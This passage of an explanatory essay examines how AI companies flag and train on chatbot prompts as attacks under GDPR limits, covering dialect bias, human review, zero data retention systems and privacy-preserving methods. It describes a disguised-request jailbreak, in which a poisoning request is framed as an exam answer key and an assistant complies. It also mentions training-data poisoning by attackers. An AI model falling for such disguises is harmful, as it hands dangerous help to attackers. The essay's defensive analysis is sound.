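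Reviewers can make this worse. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labeled offensive. Suppose that reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of the false flags in African American English and 10% of the others. These two rates are invented, but they would put about 65 and 140 harmless prompts into the training set as attacks. The dialect's share of the false "attacks" would then be

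65 / (65 + 140) ≈ 32%

The next classifier would learn from these examples to treat the dialect as a sign of danger. It would then flag more prompts written in that dialect, which would distort the following training set even more.

Bias can enter at other stages too. Developers often train chatbots with reward models, which score possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models were on average 4% less accurate for African American Language.

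Training on flagged prompts also leaves out attacks that the classifier misses. If the classifier fails to recognize a threat in Jamaican English, nobody flags it, and the company does not learn from it.

But banning the use of flagged prompts could leave the unfairness in place. A wrongly flagged prompt, once correctly labeled, is a good example of what the classifier gets wrong. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter with equal amounts of each variety of English, the gap disappeared. The speakers whom a classifier flags most often could therefore gain or lose the most from training on its mistakes, depending on how carefully the company does it. The company could also pay speakers of the dialect to write examples, which would avoid using the chats of people who opted out.

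### Do people censor themselves?

Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that people censor themselves when they are unsure whether a chat is confidential. This is plausible, especially for questions about abuse, drugs or suicide. But no known study measures how much people hold back from chatbots because a company might flag their prompts.

The survey evidence on fairness is mixed. Malki and colleagues found that people were generally reluctant to share sensitive information but struggled to get useful answers without it. Tran and colleagues found that many people discussed their health despite doubting that their chats would stay private. Some may have decided that the answer was worth the risk, while others might have stopped if they had known about flagging.

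Both surveys covered only people who used chatbots at least once a month, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped using chatbots because of privacy concerns. A company could get better evidence by announcing a change to its flagging rules in one country first, then comparing how often people there and elsewhere ask about sensitive subjects.

Explaining the practice better could also increase the chilling effect, because the practice only deters people who know about it. That is a reason to limit the practice rather than keep quiet about it. A nurse who would have stayed silent had they read a clear notice did not really accept the use of the conversation.

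### When a stranger reads the chat

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), is based on leaked documents and real prompts. It describes contractors rating and criticizing the chatbot's replies, partly to make it less flattering. This work is for ordinary improvement of the chatbot, not the review of flagged chats, but it shows what human review can involve.

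The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users about human readers, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story was published. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, and said that this applies to users who have training switched on and that it removes account identifiers first.

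Human review of flagged chats can keep a classifier's mistakes from becoming training labels, but it also threatens privacy, because a stranger may read sensitive details such as a patient's illness.

The earlier example shows how large this conflict can be. If 8.7% of flagged conversations are attacks, reviewers who pick flagged conversations at random have to read about 1,150 to find 100 attacks. At two minutes each, that takes around 38 hours, which is little work for a large company, but about 1,050 of the conversations belong to people who did nothing wrong.

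A company can reduce the intrusion by having software remove names and discard obvious false flags before anyone reads the rest. Reviewers could start with the flagged message and open the whole conversation only if they need it. For less serious flags, the company could let the user choose between human review and immediate deletion. It could not offer that choice for suspected weapons requests, since real attackers would choose deletion.

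### Terms that both sides might accept

Defenders want to learn from new attacks, and critics want to protect people who have not attacked anyone. These aims conflict less than they appear to under current policies, and meeting four conditions would give each side much of what it wants.

The first is clear notice. The company could state beside the training switch that it may still train on confirmed attacks. It could also tell users when it has flagged a chat, unless this would help an attacker or interfere with an investigation. But notice is not enough by itself. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argues that people cannot understand everything relevant to such a choice when they make it, so there must also be limits on what companies may do.

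Users also need a way to appeal. The nurse could explain in two sentences why a hospital worker asks about lethal doses, and a reviewer could correct the label. Attackers would appeal too, and some would lie, but rejecting an appeal takes the company only a few minutes. The company should not train on a chat while an appeal is open.

Requiring a reviewer to confirm a real attack before the company could override an opt-out and train on a prompt would protect people who never appeal. The reviewer would also remove anything the training example does not need. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect, so reviewers should get this information or speak the dialect themselves. Some critics would still object that an opt-out should have no exceptions. Defenders of the policy would have to accept that the company could no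 longer use prompts flagged by mistake from people who opted out, even to correct the classifier, unless those people agreed.

An independent audit could check whether the company keeps these promises. The auditor would need to know how many flagged chats enter training, how many come from people who opted out, how often appeals succeed and how the false-flag rate differs between dialects and languages. Small samples can distort that last comparison. Sabadin and colleagues show that the measured gap between the best- and worst-served languages is too large even when a system treats all languages equally, because chance alone puts some language at the top and another at the bottom. An auditor has to test enough prompts in each language to tell real discrimination from chance.

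## How can a safety system learn from attacks within these limits?

A safety system can keep learning if the company saves the technique behind each attack and deletes the conversation it came from. Several methods do this, but each reduces realism, detail or accuracy, or requires more computing. The GDPR requires some parts of this design, including time limits and a way to object, but leaves most of the engineering to the company.

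### How business customers changed the rules in 2026

Privacy demands can change how a safety system works, as a dispute between AI companies and their business customers showed in 2026. On June 9, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention with its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Organizations that had it could keep it on older models, but had to accept 30-day storage to use the new ones. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that organizations turn on storage separately for each workspace, and that requests from a workspace without it return an error. Consumers saw no difference because Anthropic already kept their chats.

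Many businesses understood the reason for the rule but found it hard to accept. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some organizations also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review any flags.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests while preserving zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas wrote the next day that his company was planning something similar with more than 100 customers. Anthropic announced Enterprise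 Frontier Safeguards on September 1. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention.

Competition probably affected the timing, but Anthropic must have started before OpenAI's preview. Anthropic says it consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, which would be hard to do in 13 days.

Both systems have now reached customers. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide, says OpenAI's phased rollout began on September 22. OpenAI's developer documentation cites the technical white paper that the company had promised for that month. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on November 24 that the first customers had received Anthropic's system, which is now in public beta. Anthropic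 refers readers to its own white paper for the threats and privacy controls behind the June rule. That rule is still the default and, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, also applies to Fable 5.2, which the company added to the list on November 9.

### Who holds the data, the keys and the alerts?

Suppose the hospital in Ghent uses an OpenAI model with zero data retention and Private Safety Processing, and the nurse asks about the lethal dose. Based on OpenAI's announcement and Convective's summary of the technical guide, the process would be roughly as follows:

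1. A classifier checks this exchange by itself, as it did before.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the hospital's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital may not delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
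3. Automated software examines related records together.
4. If the software finds a risk, the hospital receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate in its own systems and appeal, and it may choose to share the conversation with OpenAI.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards similarly uses software to analyze a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the software then creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards.

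| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft cloud | Customer's Amazon or Google cloud; Microsoft planned |
| Encryption keys | Customer can hold them | Customer can hold them |
| What the customer receives | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the provider's staff can see | Category and severity | No conversation content |
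| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| Training on the content | Only if the customer opts in | None |

Besides the exception for possible child sexual abuse images, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. In the milder form of withdrawal, it stores encrypted content on its own systems, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it.

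Anthropic's customers can store the data themselves, hold the keys and have only automated review, but they have to opt in. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the temporary return to zero data retention, for example after misuse.

Neither system helps the nurse on a consumer plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero data retention never applied to consumer versions of ChatGPT.

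Data protection law still applies to the conversations these systems handle, because software has to read the text. The provider would probably remain the hospital's processor if it runs that software only on the hospital's instructions.

The customer also has to trust that the software does only what the provider promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, proposes technical guarantees based on confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a record of which program is running, so the customer can check it. OpenAI began testing Private Inference, a product that uses confidential computing while the model runs, on November 25, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on the Chinese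 news site 凤凰网.

Moving the review to the customer can also create a new problem, because the person who investigates the flag at the hospital may be a colleague of the nurse. A colleague understands clinical questions better than a stranger, but is more likely to recognize the patient and could report the nurse to a manager. The hospital therefore needs its own rules on who may open an alert.

### What the provider can no longer learn

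A provider can detect attacks without seeing the conversations, but it cannot readily train on text it never sees. An alert marked "high severity" shows that the detector found something, but not how the attacker phrased the request. An attack that the detector misses may not produce an alert.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in 电脑商情在线's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the August dispute was about how much original content a provider needs in addition to its signals. In his view, under zero data retention the customer has to collect the evidence instead of the provider.

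The provider can still learn from paid testers, public forums, consumer chats and customers who agree to share an attack. But if most new training examples come from consumer chats, the burden of supplying conversations could become more uneven. It would fall mainly on consumers, who have the least bargaining power and had nobody to negotiate for them the exemptions that large companies obtained.

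Customers could reduce this imbalance without handing over conversations. After investigating an alert, the hospital's security team could send the provider a description of the attack technique.

### Rewriting an attack

A disguised request combines a harmful request with a technique that hides it. Chen and colleagues call the plain request *p*, the technique *a* and the resulting prompt *a(p)*. A flagged conversation contains one example of *a(p)*, often with personal details. To defend against the technique, the company needs *a*, but it can take *p* from a public list of harmful requests.

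In an invented case, a user in Antwerp wants to poison a former partner. The user asks the assistant to write the answer key for a pharmacology exam. The patient in the exam question is the former partner, described by their real name, age and asthma. The assistant explains the poisoning.

A reviewer could describe the technique as "a request for harmful instructions disguised as an exam answer key". A language model could then apply this technique to other requests, such as one for malware disguised as a computer science exam. The company can produce 50 examples this way without mentioning the former partner, the asthma or Antwerp.

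The company should then search the new examples for names, numbers and unusual phrases from the original. Someone who has read the original should also judge whether any example could still identify a person. Because attackers may submit prompts to corrupt the training data, a reviewer also has to vet every example before the company uses it.

This method supports data minimization. If the examples contain nothing about an identifiable person, a later erasure request does not affect them. The GDPR still applies to the rewriting itself.

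Rewriting flagged prompts takes a reviewer a few minutes for each new technique and may make the examples less realistic. Language models tend to write tidier prompts than attackers do, so a classifier might learn to recognize the model's style instead of the attack. No known study has measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when a company replaces its flagged prompts with rewritten ones. A company can measure this itself by testing the classifier on a small set of real attacks. Since a few real examples can be enough to generate many synthetic ones, reviewers would need to rewrite only a small share of the flagged prompts.

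### Finding patterns across many conversations

A company can also study groups of conversations without having people read them. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this (Tamkin et al., 2024). A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations and runs a final automated check for remaining private information.

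In a test on synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with about 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost roughly $50 with the models of that time.

Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with the results of its safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often flagged harmless subjects, including job seekers' resumes and fights in the game Dungeons & Dragons. The same method could show that a poisoning classifier regularly flags questions from clinicians. The company could then pay clinicians to write new examples instead of training on the nurse's prompt.

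Clio's privacy protection depends on language models following instructions, so it has no mathematical guarantee. Google researchers addressed this in *Urania* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their system adds random noise when it groups conversations and counts the keywords in each group. A language model then writes the description from the keywords alone. In a test of whether an attacker could detect that a particular conversation was in the data, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a system modeled on Clio, where guessing would score 0.5. Urania's stronger protection makes its descriptions less detailed.

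Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, further processing for statistical purposes counts as compatible with the original purpose if the company adopts suitable safeguards. Recital 162 adds that the result should be aggregate data that nobody uses to make decisions about a particular person. A monthly count of wrongly flagged clinical questions could fit this description, unlike a list of suspicious accounts.

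Aggregate analysis works well for common mistakes but poorly for new attacks. If only the user in Antwerp has tried the exam technique, a rule that drops small groups will hide it.

### Differential privacy

The noise in Urania provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

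P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, adding a person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, apart from δ.

To train a classifier this way, a developer calculates how each person's examples would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds noise to the total. The noise reduces accuracy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi and colleagues, 2016) reports that a model for reading handwritten digits was 98.3% accurate without this protection, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. This was an old and easy task, so a safety classifier could lose more accuracy or less.

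The protection has to cover everything a user wrote. Developers often define D and D′ as differing in a single example, which here would be one prompt. Suppose the nurse sends ten flagged prompts about the same patient. A limit of ε = 1 for each prompt then allows up to ε = 10 for all of them, and the factor rises from 2.7 to

e^10 ≈ 22,000

which is almost no protection. The company therefore has to group the prompts by user before adding the noise, so it needs to keep a random user code with each example until training is over.

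Even this does not fully protect the patient. If five nurses on the ward each mention the same patient, the factor for that patient could be as high as e^5, or about 148.

Differential privacy also makes it hard to learn from a rare attack. Suppose that, without the Antwerp user's prompts, the trained classifier would have a 5% chance of blocking the exam technique. At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, adding that user's prompts can raise the chance to at most

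e × 5% ≈ 14%

With two such users, the limit is about 37%, and with three it no longer rules out a good detector. The formula is meant to prevent any one person, including the first to use a new attack, from having a large effect on the model.

Differential privacy is therefore better suited to correcting mistakes that affect many people, such as clinicians whose questions a classifier blocks. It would also help the company argue that the finished classifier is anonymous, although the GDPR does not set an acceptable value of ε. But the accuracy loss may be larger for groups with fewer examples in the data, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019, so a company should check that the noise does not worsen the errors for dialect speakers.

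### A store of examples that can be deleted

A company can also keep its examples outside the model. Safety Context Retrieval, developed by Chen and colleagues, is a searchable library of attacks and safe answers. The company can erase an example by deleting its text and search entry, and the system stops using it from the next prompt onward. This is much simpler than retraining, even when the company has divided its training data to reduce the work of retraining.

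The method needs few examples. In a preliminary experiment, showing the model four examples of an attack lowered the attack's average success rate to below 10%. The system also has to find the right examples among many others. For two of the three attacks tested, it almost always did so once the store contained 8 to 16 examples of that attack, even among as many as 50,000 others. It was less accurate with requests translated into Marathi, an Indian language.

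Chen and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible because the system adds only a few examples to each prompt. But to search the store, they used a retrieval model with seven billion parameters, about as many as each of the models they were protecting. For a large commercial model, the search would add much less computation relative to what the model already uses.

A store of raw prompts would create a serious privacy risk because the system gives the stored examples directly to a model that answers the public. If the store included the nurse's original prompt, the assistant might repeat the patient's name to another user who asked about the same drug. The store should therefore contain only rewritten attacks.

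Their procedure already allows this, because developers can apply a newly found technique to harmful requests from another source. In their simulations, they added 100 examples of each new attack from a research benchmark, paired with automatically generated safe answers. A company could start using such examples within hours of confirming an attack, then add them to the classifier's training set at the next retraining.

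A company could also store an instruction instead of examples. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "response steering", in which Anthropic gives the model extra instructions when a classifier detects likely misuse, such as an attempt to generate spam. An instruction like "treat exam answer keys with the same caution as direct requests" contains no personal data, although it may work less well than examples.

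### A design for the nurse's prompt

The following design combines these methods for a consumer assistant. It assumes that both the nurse and the Antwerp user have switched off training. The numbers of days are suggestions.

**Impact assessment.** Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators generally expect one if the processing meets two of their nine criteria. Flagging and training meet at least four, because the company scores people's behavior, handles sensitive data, works on a large scale and uses new technology. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority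 before the processing starts.

When the classifier flags the nurse's question, the company stores the text and score in a detection log under a random code. It separately stores the table that links codes to accounts. Software masks names before anyone reads the text. The entry expires after 30 days unless a reviewer opens an investigation.

Within 14 days, a reviewer reads the flagged message, sees an ordinary clinical question and clears it. The company deletes the score, tells the nurse about the mistake and asks to use an edited version of the message to correct the classifier. If the nurse does not reply, the company deletes the text. The company also adds one to its count of wrongly flagged clinical questions, which staff can see only when the count includes at least 50 users.

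The reviewer confirms that the Antwerp prompt is an attack. Because it contains a threat to a real person, the company also handles it as an emergency, separately from training.

**Extraction.** The reviewer describes the exam technique, and a model writes 50 new examples. The company checks them, adds them to the example store, and includes them in the next monthly retraining.

The company deletes the nurse's text by day 30. It keeps the relevant part of the Antwerp conversation for six months in case the user disputes the ban, and longer only if there is an actual lawsuit or police investigation.

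**Objection.** A form beside the training switch lets users object to any use of flagged chats. Article 21(4) requires the company to tell users about the right to object no later than its first communication with them, clearly and separately from other information, so a sentence in the middle of a privacy policy would not be enough. The form should also be open to people without an account, such as the patient. An objection from the Antwerp user would not affect the rewritten examples, because they contain no personal data.

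The company keeps an audit record of how many prompts it flagged, confirmed and cleared, how many came from people who had opted out, and whether it deleted everything on time. The record does not need to include any text from the conversations.

| Step | What the GDPR requires | What the company can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | An assessment before starting, if the risk is likely to be high | Publishing it |
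| Detection log | A time limit and adequate security | The 30 days and the random codes |
| Confirmation | Human review on request for certain fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as some bans | Reviewing every flag before training |
| Extraction | Removing details that the training does not need | Replacing the whole prompt with synthetic examples |
| Deletion | Deleting or anonymizing data that the company no longer needs | The exact dates |
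| Objection | A clearly announced way to object | Accepting objections without reasons |
| Audit record | Records that demonstrate compliance | An independent auditor |

Some of these choices may be hard to avoid in practice. For example, the law does not expressly require a person to confirm each attack, but a company that skips this step will find it harder to show that its interests outweigh those of a user who has opted out.

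The design would leave the company with far less data. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example flags 10,940 conversations. Of these, 950 are attacks, and 12 of the attacks use new techniques. The company would train on 600 synthetic examples. After 30 days it would hold text from no more than 950 conversations, apart from edited prompts that users had agreed to share.

Reviewing all 10,940 conversations at two minutes each would take about 365 hours. To save time, the company could use software to group similar prompts so that a reviewer could clear many obvious mistakes at once. It could also raise the flagging threshold for less serious subjects, but it would then miss some attacks.

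Even with this design, the company's software processes the patient's diagnosis before it can mask the patient's name, and Article 9 has no exception that clearly fits. Fast masking and early deletion reduce the harm but do not create an exception. The company could automatically discard any flagged prompt that mentions a named person's health, unless it suggests an immediate danger. That would keep the diagnosis away from reviewers, but the software would still have to process the prompt to detect the health information, and the mistake about the nurse would go uncorrected.
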